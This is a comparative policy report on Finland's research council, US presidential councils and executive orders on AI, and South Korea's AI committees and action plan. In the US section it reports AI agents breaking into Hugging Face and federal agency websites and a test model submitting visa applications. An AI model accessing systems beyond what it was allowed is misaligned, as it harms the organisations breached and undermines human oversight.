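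By then the government was already doing some of the council's work elsewhere. Reform of the state research institutes had been on the council's agenda almost continuously, but a separate group of ministers took the decisions in 2013. The government also gave the Prime Minister's Office the job of coordinating the choice of themes for a new strategic research fund. According to Döme and O'Sullivan, the government moved research money to that office to make the research it commissioned useful to society as a whole and not only to one ministry. The council had much the same purpose. A council can lose influence this way without anyone intending it, because a prime minister who wants ministries to work together may prefer an office with money and permanent staff.

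Research spending was falling too. Public funding for R&D grew by 15% between 2006 and 2010 and then fell by 13% by 2014, according to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre. Total R&D spending, including by companies, fell from 3.75% of GDP in 2009 to an estimated 3.1% in 2015. The JRC attributes the fall to the recession and the collapse of the phone maker Nokia, which no council could have prevented. But a prime minister had first committed to the government's 4% target in the council itself, and that commitment did not protect public funding when money became short.

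In 2017 the OECD reviewed Finland's innovation policy and asked for a longer-term approach and an updated national vision. According to Aula Research's *Selvitys tiedepolitiikan parhaista käytännöistä* (2023), which the Finnish professors' union published, the education and economy ministries issued a roadmap in April 2020 for reaching 4% of GDP, the same target as before, and updated it in December 2021. The council's own vision for 2030 came out in June 2021, four years after the OECD's request and more than a year after the roadmap. Aula Research concluded that the main lines of innovation policy could still change with each new government. University professors have an obvious interest in stable funding, but the dates alone suggest that the council was following the ministries' lead.

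The council's reputation abroad was slower to change. Döme and O'Sullivan praised the council in 2023 and credited it with decision-making power, which it did not have during the years that Pelkonen and colleagues studied. Governments that look to such summaries for a model may end up copying the council as it was in the 1990s.

### The four measures

The table shows how many full meetings the evaluators counted, how much state research funding the council recommended, and how much governments provided, in millions of euros at 2012 prices.

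| Year | Meetings | Recommended | Provided | Prime minister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 4 | – | – | Matti Vanhanen |
| 2006 | 5 | 1,930 | 1,946 | Vanhanen |
| 2007 (election) | 6 | 1,953 | 1,949 | Vanhanen |
| 2008 | 6 | 2,067 | 1,953 | Vanhanen |
| 2009 | 6 | 2,182 | 2,076 | Vanhanen |
| 2010 | 6 | 2,297 | 2,197 | Vanhanen, then Mari Kiviniemi |
| 2011 (election) | 2 | 2,412 | 2,130 | Kiviniemi, then Jyrki Katainen |
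| 2012 | 5 | 2,236 | 2,055 | Katainen |
| 2013 | 5 | – | 2,002 | Katainen |

Finland's council has met often compared with similar councils, but meeting frequency is a misleading measure of its influence. The influential council of 1987 to 2003 met about three times a year, while the council of 2007 to 2010 met twice as often as its influence declined. Attendance is more informative. Over the last two terms, only two of 15 sector ministers came to more than half of the meetings, and nine came to a third or fewer. The finance minister hardly ever took part, apparently to avoid making promises about money. The 2013 meeting count excludes a sixth meeting, on 11 November, which had no quorum because no minister attended, including the prime minister.

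Pelkonen and colleagues judged that the government had carried out about nine in ten of the 2010 guidelines they could assess. But the guidelines largely collected projects that ministries had already started, so a high score was almost guaranteed. An AI council could get a similar score by listing its ministries' existing plans as its own decisions.

The funding recommendations are a harder test of the council's influence, because the finance ministry might refuse them. Governments met them in full only in 2006, and by 2011 funding was €282 million short. Larger requests were met less fully. In 2008 the council called for big increases for universities and Tekes by 2011, and each received about a third of the increase. The evaluators still thought the recommendations had raised spending, which is plausible for the years of growth, but no one can know what governments would have spent without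 them.

The Finnish case cannot show whether a prime minister's council puts safety or promotion first, because none of the council's legal duties concerned preventing harm, and the evaluators left its wider effects on health and the environment out of their study. The 2010 review mentioned regulation only as one of the tools for increasing demand for innovations. The case is evidence about a leader's authority and a council's durability, but even those lessons apply only roughly to safety. A safety-testing rule costs the state much less than a research programme, so a recession might not have weakened it as much. However, a testing rule would face opponents from the start, whereas few people lobby against research grants.

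The council was most successful at surviving changes of government. It outlasted every prime minister from 1987 to 2014, as did some of its ideas. Its 1990 review appeared under Harri Holkeri, and Esko Aho's government adopted it in 1991, although Aho's party had been in opposition. Later handovers were easier tests, since Kiviniemi belonged to Vanhanen's party and Katainen had been finance minister under both of them. Even so, the council did not meet for almost a year around the 2011 election, which brought in a prime minister from another party. It had no such pause in 2007, when Vanhanen stayed on, or in 2010, when Kiviniemi took over between elections.

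The council also learned to finish its reviews some months before an election, as it did in 2006 and 2010, so that they would be ready when the parties negotiated a new government's programme. Interviewees thought the negotiators had read the 2010 review, and Katainen's programme followed it closely on innovation policy. An AI safety institute could time its proposals the same way, whether or not the prime minister chaired a council. But the method has limits. Vanhanen chaired the council that wrote the 2006 review, yet his own programme a year later promised a new top university and a national innovation strategy, neither of which the review had mentioned.

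## United States: presidential councils and AI policy that changes with the president

Like Finland, the United States has a cabinet-level science and technology council chaired by the country's leader. Presidents have made little use of it for AI safety, relying instead on executive orders, which are written instructions to departments. An order takes effect without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Most of the American evidence is therefore about what a leader's authority can do for AI safety when it is not exercised through a council.

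### A council that presidents chair on paper

President Bill Clinton created the National Science and Technology Council by Executive Order 12881 in November 1993, giving research the kind of cabinet-level council that national security and economic policy already had. Its members include the vice-president, the heads of the main departments and agencies that fund research, the budget director and several White House advisers. The council coordinates the departments' and agencies' programmes.

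Clinton's order names the president as chair of the council. The vice-president presides when the president is absent, and the president's science adviser presides if both are absent. Nobody appears to have published a count of the meetings that presidents have chaired. The council's public record consists almost entirely of reports by its committees, where agency officials meet and the science adviser's office coordinates them. Those committees would probably work in much the same way if the order did not mention the president.

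Some of the council's work has lasted. One group of officials planned the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme shared by agencies, which Clinton launched in 2000 and Congress wrote into law in 2003 under George W. Bush. The council also developed the federal policy on research misconduct of December 2000, which defined misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and directed agencies to adopt that definition. This is probably the nearest thing to a safety rule in the council's history, but departments had little reason to resist it because it burdened researchers and universities, not an industry any of them wanted to attract.

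The council published a national AI research plan in 2016, under Barack Obama. One of its seven strategies was to make AI systems safe and secure. Updates in 2019 under Donald Trump and in 2023 under Joe Biden kept that strategy, so AI safety remained a research goal through two changes of governing party. The strategy placed no duty on any company, and a president who disliked it could ignore it.

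Clinton's council has survived five changes of president, each of which also changed the governing party. It has lasted partly because Congress has given it tasks in law, and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 relies on it to coordinate AI research. Agencies also need somewhere to divide up joint programmes, whoever is president, and the council has no signature policy that a successor would want to disown. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, describes a race for "global technology dominance". Trump put his science adviser in charge of the mission and had the agencies coordinate through the council. The council seems to have lasted because it never depended much on the president who chairs it, which is the opposite of what supporters want from an AI council.

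### Space councils, closed and reopened

Presidents have treated space policy differently, closing and reopening its council twice. Congress created the original in 1958, in the law that founded NASA, and made the president its chair. Dwight Eisenhower had little use for it, and in 1961 John F. Kennedy had Congress make the vice-president chair instead. Richard Nixon abolished it in 1973. George H. W. Bush started a new one in 1989, chaired by the vice-president, and Clinton gave its duties to his science council in 1993. Trump revived it in 2017, again with the vice-president as chair, and Biden kept it.

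Vice-President Mike Pence held eight meetings of the National Space Council between October 2017 and December 2020. Trump attended one, in June 2018, and told the Pentagon to set up a separate Space Force. The same day, he signed a directive that gave the Department of Commerce the job of warning civilian satellite operators about possible collisions. Congress created the Space Force 18 months later, but the department launched a first version of the warning service only in September 2024, more than six years after the directive. The president was not solely responsible for the delay, because Congress was slow to fund the warnings and a new armed service has more support there than a safety office does. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict roughly this result, with the visible project moving faster than the safety service.

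The council survived the change of party when Biden took office, but it met less than half as often as before. Vice-President Kamala Harris held three meetings in four years.

### Order 14110 and the White House AI Council

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It set up a White House AI Council of department heads. Biden gave the chair to Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff for policy, who could spend far more time on the council than a president could.

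The order's strictest provision used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from companies. The Department of Commerce was to collect reports from any developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The reporting requirement was binding, but it gave the government no power to stop a release.

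Most of the rest consisted of tasks for named officials, with deadlines. On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced that agencies had completed every task due by then, more than 100, on schedule. The White House was assessing its own administration's work, and many of the tasks were reports or guidelines, which are easier to deliver than rules. Even so, departments that seldom work together had met many common deadlines because the president had signed the order and a senior aide was checking. This supports the claim that ministries need the leader's authority, but it also suggests that they don't need the leader to chair a council.

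The table shows how the main safety tasks stood when Biden left office and what his successor did with them.

| Task | By 20 January 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report training plans and safety tests | Commerce had begun to demand reports; its rule for quarterly reporting was still a proposal | The order behind it was gone and the rule never became final |
| Rules for the government's own use of AI | Budget office issued them in March 2024 | Budget office replaced them in April 2025 |
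| Guidance on the risks of generative AI | Standards agency published it in July 2024 | Still voluntary; the new government ordered a revision of the framework behind it |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Science adviser's office issued a framework in April 2024 | Trump ordered a revision in May 2025 |
| Tests of frontier models by a public institute | Institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and tested a model from each before release | Institute kept, with a new name and a narrower job |

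Commerce took more than ten months to draft the proposed reporting rule, publishing it in September 2024, two months before the election. As a result, the only binding duty on companies was also the least finished of the main tasks. A quicker department might have had a final rule in place. A new government could have withdrawn that too, but it would have taken longer.

Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, according to the timeline in Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). The order had lasted less than 15 months, and the White House AI Council ended with it. Most orders are never formally revoked, but Trump had campaigned on repealing this one. The testing institute survived, as *Executive action that lasts* would suggest, because it already had staff and agreements. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* now lists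 the order as a historical note to the 2020 act, which is still law.

### What replaced it

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI that required an action plan within 180 days. The plan, *Winning the Race*, came out in July 2025 and contained more than 90 federal actions under three headings: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad. On safety, it called for research into how models work and how to control them, and for tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it included no equivalent of the reporting duty.

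In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, referring to regulation in the name of national security. The centre stayed inside the standards agency, which is part of the Department of Commerce, and continued to make voluntary testing agreements with developers. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. Such an evaluation helps protect users and also helps American companies sell their products. Since it opened, the institute has belonged to a department whose main purpose is to promote American business. Congress ended a similar arrangement for nuclear power in the 1970s, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission.

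Trump, like Biden, left others to chair AI bodies. The science adviser chairs the AI education task force announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), although its members include cabinet secretaries.

### The June 2026 orders

By spring 2026 the argument had moved inside the administration. The Fudan analysis traces this shift to April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how well a model could find and exploit software flaws. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate, with national security officials who were worried about such models on one side. On the other side, according to the Fudan analysis, White House AI adviser David Sacks wanted to keep safety reviews from turning into approval before release.

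In late May the White House had invited leading executives to the signing of an AI order, but abruptly postponed it (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June was almost identical but gave the government less time with each new model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by a lobbying firm, found that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access and the final order up to 30, while some in the industry had pushed for 14. This is a rare case in which the conflict between security and industrial policy can be measured. The president, who alone could make the decision, cut the government's maximum access time by two-thirds and gave the industry most of what it wanted.

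The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets seven deadlines. Six of them concern the defence of computer systems, including a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs. The seventh gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to do two things together:

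1. They were to write a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models pass it.
2. They were to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that joins can ask whether its model is covered, and then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. The government helps to choose those partners.

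The order also states that it authorises no mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models. It is stronger than Executive Order 14110 in that the government may now obtain the model itself and not only a report about it. It is weaker in that developers can refuse, the tests cover only cyberattacks, and the standards agency with its testing centre is now one of several offices that the leading agencies consult. The public also learns little. Four days after the 60-day period ended, De Mooy (2026) called the framework secretive in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

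The limits of the voluntary order became clear within ten days. On 12 June, according to press reports cited in the Fudan analysis, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that export controls applied to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, both for users abroad and for foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic switched off access to both models worldwide while it negotiated. Commerce was worried that Chinese or Russian military users would get the models, and it acted under export law, not the new framework. Meanwhile, the NSA kept using the earlier Mythos Preview. Supporters of leader-chaired councils could cite this as a reason to have one, since one part of the government was treating Anthropic as a danger while another was using it as a supplier. But both answered to the same president, who had signed a coordinating order days before.

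On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies, known as NSPM-11. It replaced Biden's October 2024 memorandum, whose full title ended with "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence" (AGORA, *National Security Memorandum on AI*). Biden's memorandum had made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four pillars, called adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability, and begins with a complaint that earlier governments had slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy".

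Its tasks are more balanced than that opening suggests. Eleven of them have deadlines of 90 or 120 days:

| Purpose | Dated tasks |
|---|---|
| Faster adoption and more capacity | Quicker procurement; a plan for computing power; shared data and models; a reserve of outside experts; a training curriculum |
| Rules, testing and risk | Update of the directive on autonomous weapons; policy for governing AI in security systems; strategy for managing AI risk; common testing methods |
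| Protection of American models from theft | Partnerships with companies |
| Not public | A classified annex |

Assurance here means that a system does what its military users want. The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it, which is close to what safety researchers mean by human control. The memorandum also bars companies from keeping the ability to disable or alter a system that the military depends on, and orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year.

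Fudan's analysts, citing the Council on Foreign Relations, link the clause to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon had named the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September, though a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). So the president's authority made the departments act together here, partly against a developer that wanted stricter limits than the government did.

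Outside opinion on the memorandum was divided. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), criticised it for paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Specialists writing in CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* were more favourable and listed work for Congress. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, wrote that the way the memorandum assigns responsibility to commanders continues much of Biden's approach. But Fudan reports that he also saw a difference, since Biden had relied more on testing by civilian bodies such as the standards agency.

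### The White House meeting of 29 September

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents entered the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, and in late September the company disclosed that its agents had also accessed the websites of three federal agencies, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model the day before the White House meeting.

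Trump invited 31 guests to lunch on 29 September. They included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD. *Trump's AI summit* (Kumar, 2026) also lists the heads of Palantir and Broadcom. Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, also attended. Nearly all the guests named in the press were executives, politicians or officials, and none came from a consumer group or a university.

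Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft and Amazon are not on Duball's list, although Nadella and Bezos attended the lunch. The companies promised to have internal controls to find and correct faults, and to work with independent auditors who would check that the systems behave as intended. They also promised that their AI would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

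Trump also signed it, called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it has no legal force. He said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, and he stressed self-regulation at a time when Congress was calling for stronger oversight. He also repeated his support for building data centres quickly. Apart from any obligations the companies have to their auditors, the only legally binding document from that day was an order requiring departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and to propose a federal definition of it.

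The promise on audits could still matter. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in it and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from strict rules about who may offer them, but the question is fair. A promise to be audited commits a company to little if it can choose its auditor, set the scope and keep the findings private.

Critics worried about capture can also point to political donations. In 2025 some of the biggest personal gifts to MAGA Inc., a fundraising committee that backs Trump, came from people who run or invest in AI companies. Brockman and his wife together gave it $25 million. The donations are not proof that anyone bought the outcome, since Trump had opposed AI regulation before then. Voters, however, were concerned about safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that the companies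 had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Pressure from voters may be why Trump wanted to appear on the White House driveway with the companies and a safety agreement five weeks before the midterm elections.

### A task force that reports to the president

On 4 October Trump named the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles. In announcing it, Trump spoke first of making sure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology, and then of protecting the public's interests.

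The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October without the president. The members adopted a charter, which started a 120-day window that will close in mid-February 2027. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), they commissioned a report from the president's outside science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". Control of AI systems is therefore formally on the agenda at the top of the American government. However, according to a White House account relayed in The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

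The most practical step is a system, which Michael is to build, for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). The task force's leaders warned companies that week against late reports, and their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Biden's government had also begun with reporting, under an order that lasted less than 15 months. The new system would be more useful in that it covers what goes wrong, not only what a company plans to train, but it would be weaker if companies could legally stay out.

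### The trade commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could investigate AI companies without a presidential order or a new law, because its founding act forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices and it can demand documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce its demands. In summer 2026 it opened an investigation of possible consumer protection violations by AI companies. By mid-October it had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the investigation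 could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

Two of the six companies that signed the September commitment were thus facing demands they could not decline. For more than 20 years the FTC has treated broken privacy promises as a deceptive practice, and it could try the same argument with broken safety promises. A commitment that binds only morally might then have legal consequences, though no court has yet held that this one does.

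The FTC's powers were written for consumer fraud and monopolies, and they fit AI safety badly in some ways. The agency mostly acts after something has gone wrong. It has no general power to require tests before a model's release, and it has to show that a practice deceived consumers or harmed them unfairly. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers doesn't easily fit that standard. But the FTC can compel companies to answer its questions, which the standards agency's testing centre cannot do.

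The Federal Trade Commission's status as an independent regulator is now doubtful. Congress gave the commission five members who serve seven-year terms, with no more than three from one party, and in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled in a case about the commission that presidents could not dismiss members over policy. In February 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told independent agencies to submit major draft rules to the White House and follow the president's interpretation of the law. He dismissed both Democratic members in March, and in September the Supreme Court let one of the dismissals take effect while it considered the case.

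Presidential direction also extends to the FTC's AI work. The 2025 Action Plan called for a review of the agency's earlier investigations and orders, to remove any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it cancelled an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The same month, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It instructed the FTC's chairman to issue a policy statement on when federal law overrides such laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* treats the December order as background to the June one.

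*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the intelligence director and Ferguson, the FTC chairman, as the heads of the new force. Ferguson is therefore investigating companies while helping to lead a body that reports to the president and seeks those companies' cooperation. This could make the FTC's demands more effective, because the companies know that the White House is watching, but a call from the White House could probably end the inquiry. Congress granted the powers used in the 2026 investigation, and they will outlast Trump, but the decision to use them now depends heavily on what the president wants.

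### The four measures

The table compares the American councils and task forces. Only the science council and the earliest space council had the president as formal chair.

| Body | Chair | Meetings on record | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, 1993 | President | No published count of those a president led | Still in use after five changes of party |
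| Space council, 1958 | President, then vice-president from 1961 | – | Nixon abolished it in 1973 |
| Space council, 1989 | Vice-president | – | Closed in 1993 |
| Space council, revived in 2017 | Vice-president | Eight under Pence, three under Harris | Survived the change of president in 2021 |
| White House AI Council, 2023 | Deputy chief of staff | At least one, in January 2024 | Ended with order 14110 in January 2025 |
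| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | Director of national intelligence | First official meeting on 15 October 2026 | 120-day window ends in February 2027 |

The record of American meetings offers almost no support for leader-chaired councils. The president attended the lunch of 29 September, but the guests were mainly from the companies, and nobody tried to settle a disagreement between departments. When presidents wanted departments to cooperate on AI, they signed a list of tasks and had a senior official follow up.

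The government followed through well on tasks that officials could finish themselves, but poorly wherever a company had to accept a duty. Biden's departments met more than 100 deadlines in a year, and the testing institute examined real models. But Commerce never completed its reporting rule, and the 2026 framework is voluntary and mostly secret. Outsiders also can't check part of the military's safety work because it is in the classified annex to NSPM-11.

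Safety concerns fared best when they resembled security concerns. A model that can attack banks or leak to China alarms the same officials who want the United States to lead in AI, and both 2026 documents gave those officials substantial work. When safety measures would have burdened developers, Trump usually sided with the developers: 30 days instead of 90, no licences, and self-regulation instead of rules. Biden chose differently in 2023 with the same office and much the same legal authority, so the presidency itself does not favour either safety or US leadership in AI. A leader's control of AI policy lets it move faster in whichever direction the leader prefers.

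The opposition had campaigned against Biden's executive order, and safety work only partly survived the handover of January 2025. The testing institute kept its place in the standards agency, and the 2016 research goal had already outlasted two handovers. The reporting duty was the only Biden measure that required frontier developers to tell the government what they were doing, but it depended on the executive order, which a new president could revoke alone.

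## South Korea: three presidential committees and the AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act provides for a presidential AI committee and safety duties for the largest models. In the United States, Donald Trump could end Biden's AI council and safety order with one signature because neither rested on a law. Since 2017, three South Korean presidents from alternating parties have each had a committee for AI or related technologies. A civilian chaired Moon Jae-in's committee, while Yoon Suk Yeol and Lee Jae-myung chaired their own, so the same ministries have worked with and without the president as chair.

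### A committee with a civilian chair

Moon, a liberal, set up the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution in 2017. The name comes from the idea that AI, data and connected machines will change industry as much as steam, electricity and computers did. The committee recommended policies and tried to broker agreement on regulation, and by 2020 it also served as the national AI committee. It held its 15th plenary meeting on 28 April 2020, an average of about one every two months.

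At that meeting the members approved a review of their own record, as Buaeri reported in *4th Committee Strengthens Government Policy Recommendation Function, Reflecting on "Tada Issue" Response*. They credited the committee with building the agreement behind a reform of three data laws. They also acknowledged that it had failed to lead the debate on sensitive issues such as Tada and had brought little real change in government policy. Tada was a van-hailing service that taxi drivers had fought for more than a year, and parliament had just passed a law that ended its business model.

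The contrast between these two cases supports the argument for leader-chaired councils. Many ministries and companies stood to gain from the data reform, whereas in the Tada dispute either the taxi drivers or the company had to lose, and a civilian chair had no authority over the transport minister. The committee's remedies were modest. It would send recommendations two or three times a year instead of once, and hold a plenary every quarter to keep better track of ministries' policies.

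Yoon, a conservative, took office in May 2022, and his government soon announced that it would cut about 20 presidential committees to five. Moon's committee closed that year. Shin, a former telecoms executive, was among those who objected. In *Expand — not dismantle — the committee*, he argued that it had failed because Moon did not chair it, which left it as an "advisory arm" of the science ministry. He wanted the president to chair a stronger body, with the prime minister and an expert as vice-chairs. As evidence he cited South Korea's position in international competitiveness rankings, which depends on far more than one committee. But the committee's members had made a similar diagnosis, and two years later Yoon tried the main part of Shin's proposal, a committee chaired by the president.

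### The president takes the chair

Yoon chaired the first plenary of the National AI Committee on 26 September 2024. The committee had 30 members from outside government, ten ministers and two presidential officials, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024). One of the committee's five subcommittees, led by a professor from the technology university KAIST, dealt with safety and trust.

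The agenda was mostly about growth. Yoon wanted South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The head of the chipmaker SK Hynix presented the private sector's investment plans, and two ministries presented strategies for AI and for its use in industry. Yoon also promised to reform copyright and privacy rules so they would not obstruct innovation. Participants raised safety in the discussion afterwards.

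Yoon declared martial law ten weeks later, and in mid-December parliament impeached him, which suspended him from office. The committee did not depend on Yoon personally, because the chair belongs to the office. Choi Sang-mok presided over its third plenary on 20 February 2025 as acting president, while also serving as finance minister, the minister responsible for the economy.

All three items on the February agenda promoted the industry. They covered computing power, start-ups and data, and came with plans for 18,000 advanced processors and an investment fund of about 3 trillion won (roughly $2 billion), according to Venture Square's *National Artificial Intelligence Commission, 3rd National Artificial Intelligence Commission held*. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, presented the data item, which proposed letting AI developers use more unedited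 video and other original data, and creating special exceptions for personal information. A privacy regulator may well design such exceptions more carefully than an industry ministry would. But critics of leader-chaired councils fear this kind of case, where a regulator goes to a council on industrial growth and proposes loosening its own rules.

### What Lee changed

Lee, who belongs to the same party as Moon, won the presidential election of June 2025 after promising to strengthen the committee and lead AI policy himself. On 4 September he issued a decree that renamed it the National AI Strategy Committee and widened its powers. The table draws on a comparison in *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), by the law firm 법무법인 세종.

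| | Yoon's committee | Lee's council |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 45 | 50 |
| Vice-chairs | One | Three, including a full-time civilian (the standing vice-chair) |
| Powers | Decides on major AI policies, research and investment strategy, infrastructure and regulation | The same, plus long-term national strategy, coordination between ministries, and checks on whether ministries carry out AI policy |
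| Added ministers | – | Defence, health, environment, labour, small business |
| Ministries' AI officers | No joint council | A council of vice-ministers and deputy mayors, whose chair the president appoints |

On paper, Lee's decree provides most of what supporters of leader-chaired councils ask for. The ministers for health and defence, who would matter in a serious AI accident, now have seats, although Finland's experience suggests that such ministers may not use them. The law firm concluded that the old committee had focused on giving advice and the new one would be a real "control tower", but it published that view the day after the decree took effect, so it was describing the government's intentions.

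### A hundred meetings and a plan

The council's first job was to write a national action plan. In the three months after the launch on 8 September 2025, its eight subcommittees, six task forces and other groups held about 100 meetings, plus an overnight debate. They had a draft by November, then briefed 330 organisations and invited public comments. Most of the council's work happened outside the plenaries.

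The second plenary, in late February 2026, approved five items, Jin-ho Lee of DigitalToday reported. They included the action plan, a redesign of the government's computer systems, and K-Moonshot, a programme to use AI on 12 national research goals by 2035. The council also approved a roadmap for outside security researchers to report software flaws and for organisations to fix and publish them. The science ministry and the National Intelligence Service were to run a pilot in 2026, with legislation to follow once more organisations had joined.

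*대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI action plan, contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations. Each recommendation names a ministry or agency. Most have a deadline, and 266 are due by the end of 2026. This makes the plan much easier to check than the guidelines of Finland's council. The science ministry leads 121 recommendations (37%), the industry ministry 31, the intelligence service ten and the council nine.

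### Safety and industry in the plan

None of the plan's 12 strategic areas is devoted to safety. They cover computing and data, new technology, skilled workers, AI models, regulatory reform, industry, public services, regional development, culture, defence, welfare and international cooperation. The first two areas contain 14 tasks, divided as follows.

| Purpose | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
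| Computing power, data centres and networks | 3 | At least 50,000 advanced processors by the end of 2028 |
| Data | 3 | A national data platform by the end of 2026 |
| Research and new technology | 4 | A national institute for superintelligence by the end of 2026 |
| Organisation of government | 1 | Division of work between the chief officers for technology, AI and data |
| Security | 3 | Security research at about 3% of the R&D budget by 2030 |

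The three security tasks contain 23 recommendations, and many of them also support an industry. They include tax relief for small companies that buy Korean security software, a larger investment fund and a programme for promising security firms. About six deal with harm that AI systems might cause or help someone to cause:

- permanent checks on models developed in South Korea
- safeguards against AI agents and robots that malfunction or exceed their permissions
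- protection against leaks from high-impact systems trained on personal data
- detection of deepfakes and AI-written malware
- a standing team of experts who attack public-sector AI to find its weaknesses
- preparation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that involve AI

The first five recommendations have deadlines between mid-2026 and the end of 2027, but the sixth, which covers the worst outcomes, has none. The intelligence service leads three of the six, so much of this work will be hard for outsiders to check.

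These 14 tasks are too few to estimate what share of the whole plan concerns safety, since the other 85 range from schools to military procurement. They do show that the government sets goals differently for industry and safety. The industrial recommendations include numerical targets, such as raising South Korea's share of the world market for system chips from about 3% to at least 10% by 2030. Most of the safety recommendations set a deadline for a ministry to write a plan or build a system, but no standard for how well it has to work.

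The proposed superintelligence institute is another example. The plan justifies it on the grounds that countries are racing towards general AI and Korean research is scattered, and calls for it to have guaranteed independence and top researchers. The main text of the task doesn't mention how to keep a superintelligent system under control.

Funding is harder to compare because the recommendations in these two areas contain almost no sums, and the figures announced elsewhere are for industry and research. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the science ministry's 2026 plan for strategic technologies includes 8.6 trillion won (about $5.7 billion) for research and development. She also describes a new innovation fund of 763 billion won for AI, chips and other technologies. She gives no comparable figure for safety. Some of the research money may pay for safety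 work, but the government has not made it easy to see how much.

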